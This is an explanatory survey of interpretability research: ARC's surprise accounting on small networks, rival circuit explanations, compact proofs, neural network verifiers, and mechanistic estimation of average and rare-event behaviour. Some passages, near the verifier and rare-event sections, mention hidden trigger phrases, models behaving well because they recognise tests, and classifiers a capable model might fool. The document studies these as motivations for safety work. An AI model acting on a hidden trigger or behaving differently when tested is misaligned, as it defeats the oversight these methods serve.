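ARC regards a network as fully understood when this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. For instance, if training in effect picked one network out of 2⁴⁰, it supplied 40 bits of optimisation. An explanation with a much higher total has missed some of the structure, because it treats some facts that share a cause as separate coincidences.

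Both sides of this comparison are hard to measure. The number of bits a fact requires depends on what one assumes a random network would look like, and there is no settled way to choose that assumption. The number of bits of optimisation is usually unknown, although it cannot exceed the number of bits in the weights.

### The ten-parameter network

ARC's researchers analysed a network trained to find the smaller of two numbers, then built by hand the network of the same size described at the start. The trained network is wrong on about one in 13,000 pairs.

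It is a recurrent network, which means that it takes in one number at a time and uses the same weights at each step. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged. After rescaling the neurons in this way, ARC could write the network as

    a  = ReLU(x₀)                      b  = ReLU(−x₀)
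    a′ = ReLU(−p·a + q·b + x₁)         b′ = ReLU(r·a − s·b − x₁)
    score₀ = t·a′ − u·b′               score₁ = −v·a′ + z·b′

The eight letters from p to z here stand for positive weights, where p and s are at most 1 and q and r are at least 1.

The network is linear as long as the same neurons stay on. It therefore divides the plane of possible inputs into regions, separated by rays from the origin, and within each region

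    score₁ − score₀ = c₀x₀ − c₁x₁

for some positive c₀ and c₁. When x₀ is positive, there are three regions:

| Position of x₁ | Neurons on at the second step | c₀ / c₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Above r·x₀ | a′ | p |
| Between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | a′ and b′ | a weighted average of p and r |
| Below p·x₀ | b′ | r |

In the top region, x₁ is larger than x₀ and the difference between the scores is negative, so the network correctly chooses position 0. In the bottom region it correctly chooses position 1. Mistakes are possible only in the middle region, where the network switches its answer at x₁ = (c₀/c₁)x₀ instead of at x₁ = x₀. Three similar regions cover negative values of x₀, with q and s in place of r and p.

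In both middle regions, c₀/c₁ differs from 1 by at most about 1/2,048. The weighted average of the weights p and r has to be close to 1, but p and r do not each have to equal 1. The network is therefore wrong only when the two inputs are almost equal.

This is enough to calculate the error rate. If the inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the point (x₀, x₁) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. A line whose slope differs from 1 by 1/2,048 makes an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian with the line x₁ = x₀. There is one such wedge for positive x₀ and one for negative x₀, and a full circle is 2π radians, so

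    error rate ≈ 2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This agrees closely with the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

ARC counts the surprise like this:

| Fact about the network | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of p, q, r and s is above or below 1 | 4 |
| Which of c₀ and c₁ is larger in the four outer regions | 4 |
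| Match between c₀ and c₁ in the two middle regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after this, because the calculation is practically exact. The count is only approximate, because c₀/c₁ is p, q, r or s in the four outer regions. The third row therefore repeats information from the second, and the total could be 36.

ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation that selected the network, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle regions nearly agree. This judgement is reasonable, but it is not a separate measurement. The weights contain 320 bits at 32 bits each, but that is only an upper limit. The claim that the network is accurate is much better supported than the claim that the explanation is as short as it should be.

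### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, and it finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. ARC's researchers no longer considered a region-by-region explanation adequate, so they used approximate symmetries among the weights to handle similar regions together. This produced two estimates of the accuracy that were roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they "more-or-less" fully understand this network, but are less sure than they are about the ten-parameter one. They also used the analysis to construct a version with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

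A network with 16 neurons and 432 parameters finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. Its neurons go through ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns of on and off. Far fewer can occur, but the number of regions generally grows exponentially with the number of steps, so analysing the weights region by region meets the same problem as testing every input. At 32 bits each, the network's weights contain 13,824 bits. With more than 13,824 regions, an explanation that used one bit per region would be longer than the weights and could not meet ARC's standard. Going through the regions one by one would also take far more computation than sampling.

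ARC's researchers therefore looked for features, and decoded five of the 16 neurons. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, have almost no input from the rest of the network. At each step, with x as the new number, they compute approximately

    new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)
    new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. By the same identity that made the one-neuron maximum network work, their sum is always the largest number so far. Three more neurons build on these two. If the network has just received 2, 5, 3 and 4, their values are approximately:

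| Neuron | What it holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest number before the latest | 5 |
| 4 | Excess of the latest number over that, or 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number so far, minus the latest | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the second-latest number (3) | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the third-latest number (5) | 4 − 4 = 0 |

If all the numbers are negative, zero takes the place of the largest. Leaving out the 5 reduces the value from 1 to 0, so the 5 must be the largest number and exceed the second-largest by 1. ARC's researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand that computes such a maximum for each of the ten positions. It is 99 per cent accurate but needs 22 neurons, so the trained network, which has only 16, must do at least part of the task differently.

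Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so they do not separate into small groups like this. ARC's researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. Their descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors grow as neurons build on one another. Most importantly, the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate the accuracy well. Estimating the accuracy from the weights as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation is an easier goal than full understanding, but ARC would still consider it a major breakthrough.

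### Attempts by other researchers

One of the readers who tried ARC's challenge in the comments on its post found that simple formulas closely fitted the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit, though nearer 0.95 for some groups of inputs). The formulas use the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest one arrived. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce those activations, and had not looked at ten of the other neurons.

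Another reader, Keane, set every input to zero except the two largest. The network then gave the right answer every time, and its behaviour was much easier to follow. Its 16 activations trace a spiral over successive steps, and the output weights convert the position on the spiral into a position in the sequence. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, distinguishes the largest number from the second-largest. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so the network appears to use all of them.

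Keane also wrote the computation as a product of matrices. Once we know which neurons are on at each step, the remaining steps are linear. When the largest number comes before the second-largest, the three strongest directions account for 94 to 98 per cent of the variation in the output scores. When it comes after, a single direction accounts for 87 to 93 per cent.

This description is more complete than ARC's, but it does not explain the 95.3 per cent accuracy. The network makes no mistakes when only two inputs are nonzero, so its mistakes must come from the other eight inputs, which the simplification removes. Keane's formula also needs a different matrix for each of the 90 pairs of positions, and it takes the patterns of active neurons from runs of the network. A mechanistic estimate would have to deduce those patterns, and the correlations between neurons, from the weights.

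ARC has since organised a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, on multilayer perceptrons with random weights. These networks are untrained, so progress on them would not necessarily reveal the algorithm in the 432-parameter network.

### Several explanations for one network

Even an explanation that passes every test may have rivals that pass too. Consider XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. It can be written in several ways, including

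    (x or y) and not (x and y)
    (x and not y) or (y and not x)

The two formulas give the same answers but use different intermediate results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and searched for explanations that met the field's usual criteria.

The researchers first tested the possible subsets of neurons and connections as separate networks, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labelled as logic gates in 536 ways that fitted their activations. This is possible because the same neuron can fit more than one label. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an "or" gate if activations above 0.5 count as true, and an "and" gate if only those above 1.5 do.

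The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that might hold each algorithm's intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with ones from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

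When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations, each a labelled circuit, rose from 38 to 910,000, although their search missed many of the larger circuits. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

Some of this ambiguity comes from weak tests. A circuit can work in isolation without being what the full network relies on, as with the six pieces that predicted "her". The tests that swapped activations left the rest of the network in place, but incompatible explanations still passed them. XOR also has only four possible inputs (plus the random noise added in training), so researchers have few ways to tell two algorithms apart.

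Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably, just as physicists can choose between two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses needs stricter criteria, such as an account of why the parts outside the circuit do not matter. In their experiments, more than one explanation remained even when they chose the smallest circuit. ARC's standard does not require uniqueness either, because two explanations could each take 40 bits.

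Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without trying to identify it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task, then compare the variants' internal activations. For networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, the similarity score averaged 0.43 among four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between those and two counting algorithms. The researchers had written these algorithms themselves, so they knew the right answer. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the method relies on circuits that other researchers had already found, so mistakes in identifying those circuits could affect the comparison.

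*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem also occurs in networks that were not built to study it, including Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that circuits obtained through different, equally defensible choices of analysis are not functionally interchangeable, which makes the problem more serious than having several descriptions of the same computation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), researchers tested every subset of the small groups of neurons that would normally serve as explanations in three families of language models. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

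## Does understanding the weights shorten proofs about all inputs?

The usual tests check an explanation of a network only on particular inputs, so several incompatible explanations can pass. A proof about every input is a stricter test. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about its behaviour with far less work than running it on every input. Gross and colleagues used this idea to measure explanations, in an approach they call compact proofs.

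### A guarantee that survives a wrong explanation

A compact proof relies on a program called a verifier. The verifier takes in the network's weights and returns a number that must never exceed the network's true accuracy:

    verifier(weights, explanation) ≤ true accuracy

The explanation can be a separate input to the verifier or part of its code. Researchers first prove that the inequality holds for every possible set of weights, even if the explanation is false. Running the verifier on one network then completes the proof for that network. A bad explanation can therefore make the guarantee useless, such as "at least 0 per cent", but not false.

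A proof is better when its guarantee is closer to the model's true accuracy and when checking it takes less computation. A good explanation should make the guarantee tighter, the proof shorter, or both. The proof must allow for the worst case in anything left unexplained, so it tests an explanation more strictly than ablation experiments, which usually substitute zeros or averages.

### Finding the largest of K numbers

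Gross and colleagues tried this on the small attention-only transformer described at the start, which outputs the largest of K whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 such networks for K = 4, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent, and wrote 102 proof strategies.

The networks all work in much the same way. The QK circuit, the product of matrices that determines attention, gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The order of the numbers and the last number have little effect. The OV circuit, the product of matrices that determines what the attention head copies, raises the score of whichever number receives attention, so the largest number usually gets the highest score. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and the largest of four random numbers is that small in only about one in 7,000 inputs.

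The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64ᴷ inputs. A much shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the head's output further towards a wrong answer than copies of the worst of them would. If the network answers correctly on 50, 10, 10, 20 and on 50, 30, 30, 20, even in the least favourable order, it also answers correctly on 50, 10, 30, 20.

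Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and two of the other three positions hold numbers below 50. The verifier fills both positions with each of the 50 smaller numbers in turn. If 45 of them cause no mistake, every combination of those 45 is safe:

    50 checks guarantee 3 × 45² = 6,075 of the 3 × 50² = 7,500 inputs

(There are three ways to choose the two positions.) With more positions, the number of guaranteed inputs grows exponentially but the number of checks for each case does not. The guaranteed share tends to shrink, because a combination counts only if all its numbers are safe. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to test larger values of K, including these:

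| K | Operations to run every input | Operations for the shorter proof | Accuracy the shorter proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |

For K = 20, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the shorter proof takes less than two minutes.

So a proof based on the weights can avoid exponential computation. Most of this saving comes from the averaging argument, which works for any one-layer attention-only transformer, rather than from knowing what the network learned. The main learned fact the proof uses is that the order of the numbers hardly matters.

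The guarantee is also loose. For K = 4 it allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, but the actual number is about 13,000. Testing the network on 10,000 random inputs would estimate its accuracy with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. Unlike a random sample, though, the proof also identifies which inputs the network is certain to answer correctly.

### What a fuller explanation adds

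The shorter proof checks combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Its cost grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, v. Another 100 strategies use more of the explanation to avoid going through every such triple. For example, they treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst about the whole group. With a residual stream of width d, the results for K = 4 include:

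| Proof | Growth in cost | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | vᴷ⁺¹Kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check triples | v³K² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs | v²K² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, with the cheapest bounds on two of the circuits | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

Going from triples to pairs reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points. Much of the loss comes from bounding parts of the network separately. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 63. The total is always 0, but a proof that bounds each part separately has to allow for −63. Moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst case reduces this loss. Without that step, the guarantee would drop from 70.2 per cent to 34.9 per cent.

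Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, given what each proof assumes. Brute force leaves 2³⁰, one score for each possible answer to each input. The triples proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the proofs that take less compute leave between 2¹² and 2¹³. The network has only 8,320 parameters, so even the fullest explanation is not dramatically simpler than the weights. For instance, the researchers could not find a low-compute way to bound the OV circuit without multiplying out its matrices.

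Some evidence suggests that the guarantees measure how good an explanation is. Many of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number receiving it. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees were tighter for networks that came closer to meeting this assumption.

### Compounding structureless errors

Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle is noise. They split the table of attention scores into a few simple pieces and a leftover, which is the product of four matrices with no visible pattern. In the network they studied most closely, the leftover changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. The scores of consecutive numbers differ by about 7, so the leftover is nearly harmless.

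A verifier can discover this by multiplying the four matrices, but a cheaper proof has to bound the leftover without doing so. The last column of this table divides each bound by 7, to show how many steps between consecutive numbers it could cancel out:

| Method | Bound on the leftover | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
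| Largest singular value of each matrix, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, passed through one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norm of each matrix, multiplied together | 2,732 | 390 |

The last bound is useless, because there are only 63 steps between 0 and 63. (The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.) Even the method that gives the bound of 97 weakens the guarantee. Proofs that used it on the attention scores guaranteed an average of 31.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.5 per cent for proofs that used a tighter method.

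A short calculation shows why the bounds grow so quickly. When two of these matrices are multiplied, each entry of the result is a sum of 32 products. If the products are all of size r and have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about √32 × r. A verifier that knows nothing about the signs must allow for 32 × r. It therefore overestimates by a factor of √32, or about 5.7, at each multiplication:

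    after 3 multiplications:     5.7³   ≈ 180
    after 10 multiplications:    5.7¹⁰  ≈ 34 million

The measurements fit this well. The four Frobenius norms multiply to 1,932, about 160 times the norm of the actual product, which is about 12.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise cancels in a network. If so, a person could understand every mechanism in a network and still have no short proof that the noise is harmless. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees, as ARC does.

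### Rival explanations of group-operation networks

Researchers have also used compact proofs to compare explanations. One disputed case concerns networks that combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Given any two of the 120 possible rearrangements, the network has to output the one that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices, much as the modular addition network combines rotations. For the same task, Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed that the neurons rely on cosets, which are subsets of the rearrangements that share a structure. For example, a neuron might detect whether the combined rearrangement moves the first object to third place. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite this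 dispute as an example of two seemingly valid explanations that contradict each other.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. In a typical circuit, each rearrangement permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors has at least one neuron of its own. Another four-dimensional representation would need at least 100 neurons, which explains why networks learn it less often than this one.

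The new explanation leads to a short proof because an idealised network of this kind treats all inputs symmetrically, so running it on one input shows that it is right about all 14,400. The verifier then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones. It counts an input as correct if the idealised network's winning margin is larger than that distance.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried the verifiers on each. A verifier based on cosets guaranteed 0 per cent accuracy every time. Their own verifier guaranteed 50.4 per cent on average and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. Its guarantees were near 100 per cent for about half the networks and 0 per cent for most of the others. Many of the networks where it failed did not fit the explanation. Some, for instance, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. For the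 55 networks in which the researchers found no such departure, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

A guarantee of 0 per cent is weak evidence against the coset explanation, because Wu and colleagues had to write the verifier for it themselves and accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. The high guarantees for their own explanation are much stronger evidence in its favour. Interventions were less informative. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation by altering parts of a network and measuring the effect. When Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network to which that explanation could not apply, the results still appeared to support it.

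### The MLP in modular addition

Nanda and colleagues had described what enters and leaves the MLP layer in their modular addition network, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for networks that add modulo 59 using the variant that averages points on a circle. For a circle with frequency k, the neurons together approximate an integral:

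    ∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full turn of φ. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

This makes it possible to bound the layer's error from the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve, without trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs. In the main network, the actual errors were 3 to 5 per cent of the integral's average size, while the bounds were 48 to 70 per cent. Any bound below 100 per cent is some evidence for the explanation, but these are more than ten times the actual errors. Overlaps between some rectangles partly offset gaps between others, and Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate that cancellation efficiently. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 had neurons that fitted the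 pattern closely enough for this analysis.

### Attempts on language models

Researchers wrote all these verifiers by hand, for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to build a proof from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for several layers at once. The proof follows the difference between the real activations and the crosscoder's version of them from layer to layer:

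    error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + (new error in this layer)

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error after 20 layers is more than 10,000. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds within individual MLP layers but not for the whole model.

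Part of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders to avoid this. In the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the benefit of the full set, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. This training method could tighten proofs, but it has not yet produced a useful guarantee for a complete language model.

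In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied formal verification to sparse autoencoders and transcoders from models with up to 2 billion parameters. They built a region of activations around a sentence by replacing its words with synonyms, then bounded how far the substitute layer could differ from the original anywhere in that region. In GPT-2, the gaps were larger in later layers. The errors they found by searching for bad inputs also grew, so loose bounds were not the only reason. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier reduced its bound by about 90 per cent. Each result applies to one layer, because the verifiers do not yet scale to a whole language model.

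### General-purpose verifiers

Most neural network verifiers use no explanation of what a network has learned. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on each layer's activations from the range of allowed inputs. If the final limits are too loose to settle the question, it divides the problem into cases. It came first among the tools tested in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

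The 2026 benchmarks included vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, more than 16,000 times as many as the network Gross and colleagues studied, which finds the largest of four numbers. But a typical problem in the competition is to determine whether any small change to the pixels of one image could change the answer, whereas Gross and colleagues proved a statement about every input their network can receive.

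General-purpose verifiers can also check explanations. The method in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* joins a vision model and a proposed circuit into one network with a shared input, then uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs stay close for every image in a small region. Circuits found by testing sample images failed this check even when the region was extremely small.

Neither a local guarantee nor an average one would rule out a rare trigger such as the ten-token phrase. The phrase may lie outside the region of inputs that a local proof covers, and a model guaranteed to behave properly on 99.9999 per cent of inputs could still misbehave every time the phrase appears.

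## Can the weights predict average behaviour more cheaply than sampling?

Worst-case proofs are loose largely because they must allow for the possibility that noise does not cancel. An estimate based on the assumption that it does cancel can be much closer to the truth, although it guarantees nothing. ARC's researchers want to deduce such estimates from the weights and use them in place of random sampling. Sampling is hard to beat because its error does not depend on the number of possible inputs.

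### The matching sampling principle

Suppose a computer has time for N runs of a network. Random sampling then estimates the network's average output with an expected squared error of

    variance of the output / N

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that a mechanistic procedure can always do at least as well. According to this conjecture, the matching sampling principle, every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the parameters has a piece of advice, such that for every N:

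- the estimator takes no longer than about N runs of the network;
- its squared error is no larger than that of sampling;
- it is mechanistic.

The advice describes the network's structure. It can be about as long as the list of parameters, and it doesn't have to be understandable to humans. To keep the advice from simply containing the answer, ARC gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. There are exponentially many contexts, so the advice is too short to list the answer for each one.

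The principle makes understanding measurable. Researchers can give two methods the same amount of computation and compare their errors, without having to judge whether an explanation is convincing.

One of ARC's examples shows how an estimator can use a circuit's structure in place of random sampling. The circuit has 100 input bits, but only the first ten affect its output, and its outputs for the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits are effectively random. With 512 runs, sampling typically misses the average by about 2.2 percentage points. An estimator given the ten relevant bits as advice can run 512 different combinations and count half of the remaining 512 as returning 1. Its typical error is about 1.1 points, and with 1,024 runs it has no error. The gain is modest because this circuit has little structure, which is why ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling.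 ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The estimator may run the network on some inputs, but it must not assume that other inputs behave similarly. Suppose the advice suggests that a network with n input bits returns 0 on average, but 100 random inputs all return 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ because it counts only the inputs it has checked. If the network does always return 1, the advice should include the reason.

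ARC's reason for ignoring such strong evidence is that a model might behave well in tests because it recognises them, so its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Ignoring the evidence would make no sense if accuracy were the only aim. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View* applies the same rule to individual neurons and anything else computed from the model.

The missing definition also makes the principle hard to test. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find a fully formal substitute. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all positive integers N is infinite. The researchers conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors have a finite sum. They could then have asked AI systems to search for estimators with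 this precise property.

Hilton and colleagues had worked on the conjecture for about six months when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and they consider it only a small piece of evidence against the principle. But the principle still has no version precise enough to prove or refute.

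### Rare events

ARC cares most about events too rare for sampling to find. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring each condition separately takes about three million runs in total. This shortcut depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they tend to occur together, the estimate could be far too low.

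ARC hopes to use such estimates in training. Another system would classify outputs as catastrophic or not, and training would reduce the estimated probability of a catastrophic output. The model could then learn to avoid a catastrophe that never occurred in its training data. The plan also requires a classifier that a capable model cannot fool, and building one is a separate unsolved problem.

For rare events, though, matching sampling is a very low standard. If an event has a small probability p, estimating it from N samples gives a squared error of about p/N, while always estimating zero gives p². Estimating zero is therefore more accurate whenever p is below 1/N. A ten-token trigger phrase that appears in one random input in 10³³ is far below that threshold for any practical N, so an estimator could be more accurate than sampling without finding the phrase. ARC is also relying on the hope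 that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will far outperform it on highly structured ones.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC introduced cumulant propagation, its most developed mechanistic method, in 2022. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, worked out a version for multilayer perceptrons with random weights. The method starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, without ever running the network on an input.

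The description consists of cumulants. The first cumulant of a neuron's activation is its mean, the second is its variance, and the third measures how lopsided its distribution is. Cumulants above the second are zero for a normal (Gaussian) distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

Two neurons are enough to show the steps. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and let

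    z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂
    z₂ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂

Both sums are normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so they are independent. The network then applies ReLU to each, giving a = ReLU(z₁) and b = ReLU(z₂). Standard formulas give the cumulants of a, and those of b are the same:

    mean            = 1/√(2π)        ≈ 0.399
    variance        = 1/2 − 1/(2π)   ≈ 0.341
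    third cumulant                   ≈ 0.326

The third cumulant is not zero because ReLU has replaced half of the distribution with zeros. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes y = 2a − b. Since a and b are independent, their cumulants add up after multiplication by the weight, its square or its cube:

    mean            = 2 × 0.399 − 0.399   ≈ 0.40
    variance        = 4 × 0.341 + 0.341   ≈ 1.70
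    third cumulant  = 8 × 0.326 − 0.326   ≈ 2.3

To estimate the average of ReLU(y), the method first treats y as normal, then corrects for the third cumulant. Writing μ for the mean, σ² for the variance, κ₃ for the third cumulant, and φ and Φ for the standard normal density and cumulative distribution:

    normal approximation  = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)      ≈  0.744
    correction            = −κ₃ μ φ(μ/σ) / (6σ³)     ≈ −0.026
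    estimate                                         ≈  0.718

The exact answer is 0.646, so the correction removes only about a quarter of the error. The method does badly here because y depends on just two neurons, and sums of many independent quantities are much closer to normal. If y summed 256 independent neurons like a with equal weights, its distribution would be only one-sixteenth as lopsided as that of a single neuron.

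The neurons in a layer are not independent, so the method also needs cumulants for pairs, triples and larger groups of neurons. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants and 16.8 million third-order ones. The user chooses the highest order to track, and the method leaves out everything above it.

Ignoring higher terms can be harmless for two different neurons but not for one neuron paired with itself. If two neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ before ReLU, and are jointly normal, their covariance afterwards is

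    ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

In a wide random network, ρ is typically about 1/√n for two different neurons, where n is the width. At width 256 that is 1/16, and the first two terms are accurate to about one part in 160,000. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so ρ is 1, and the same two terms are about 3 per cent too low at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore use a different method for variances and other cumulants with repeated neurons. Without this and one other adjustment, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

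### Random networks of width 256

For networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that cumulant propagation can reach a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and errors of at most about 1/n². Second-order propagation takes about as much computation as n runs of the network but is about as accurate as n² samples. At width 256, ignoring constant factors, it would match the accuracy of about 65,000 samples with the computation of 256. Each further order reduces the squared error by another factor of about n and increases the computation by a similar factor.

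The constant factors matter in practice, so the researchers also tested ReLU networks, using 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With 4 hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling over a range of computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same accuracy. The advantage shrank quickly with depth:

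| Hidden layers | Computation sampling needs for the same accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times as much |
| 4 | Mostly 10 to 100 times as much |
| 8 | Less than fourth-order propagation needs |

These figures count arithmetic operations. In actual running time the method was often slower than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised the code.

To test the methods on rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a step function that returns 1 when its input is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. Third-order propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30 per cent for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, which are 100 times too rare to expect even one in that many samples. It outperformed sampling and three other methods until the events were nearly 10,000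 times too rare.

This result is the best evidence that reading weights can reveal what sampling misses, but this kind of rare event is easy to estimate. An output above 3 lies in the tail of a smooth distribution, and the method can extrapolate to it from the mean, variance and third cumulant. A network's response to a trigger phrase trained into it would not lie in such a tail.

ARC has also matched sampling on several other problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) estimates quantities such as the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. None of these problems has learned parameters, so the estimators need no advice. The problems therefore test only part of the matching sampling principle, because they don't require finding an explanation of a trained structure.

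### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In June 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited anyone to improve on these methods in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average output within a fixed amount of computation. They may use sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

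The first prize round made the problem much harder for cumulant propagation by raising the depth from 8 layers to 32 while keeping the width at 256 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The budget was 272 billion operations per network, enough to run about 65,000 random inputs.

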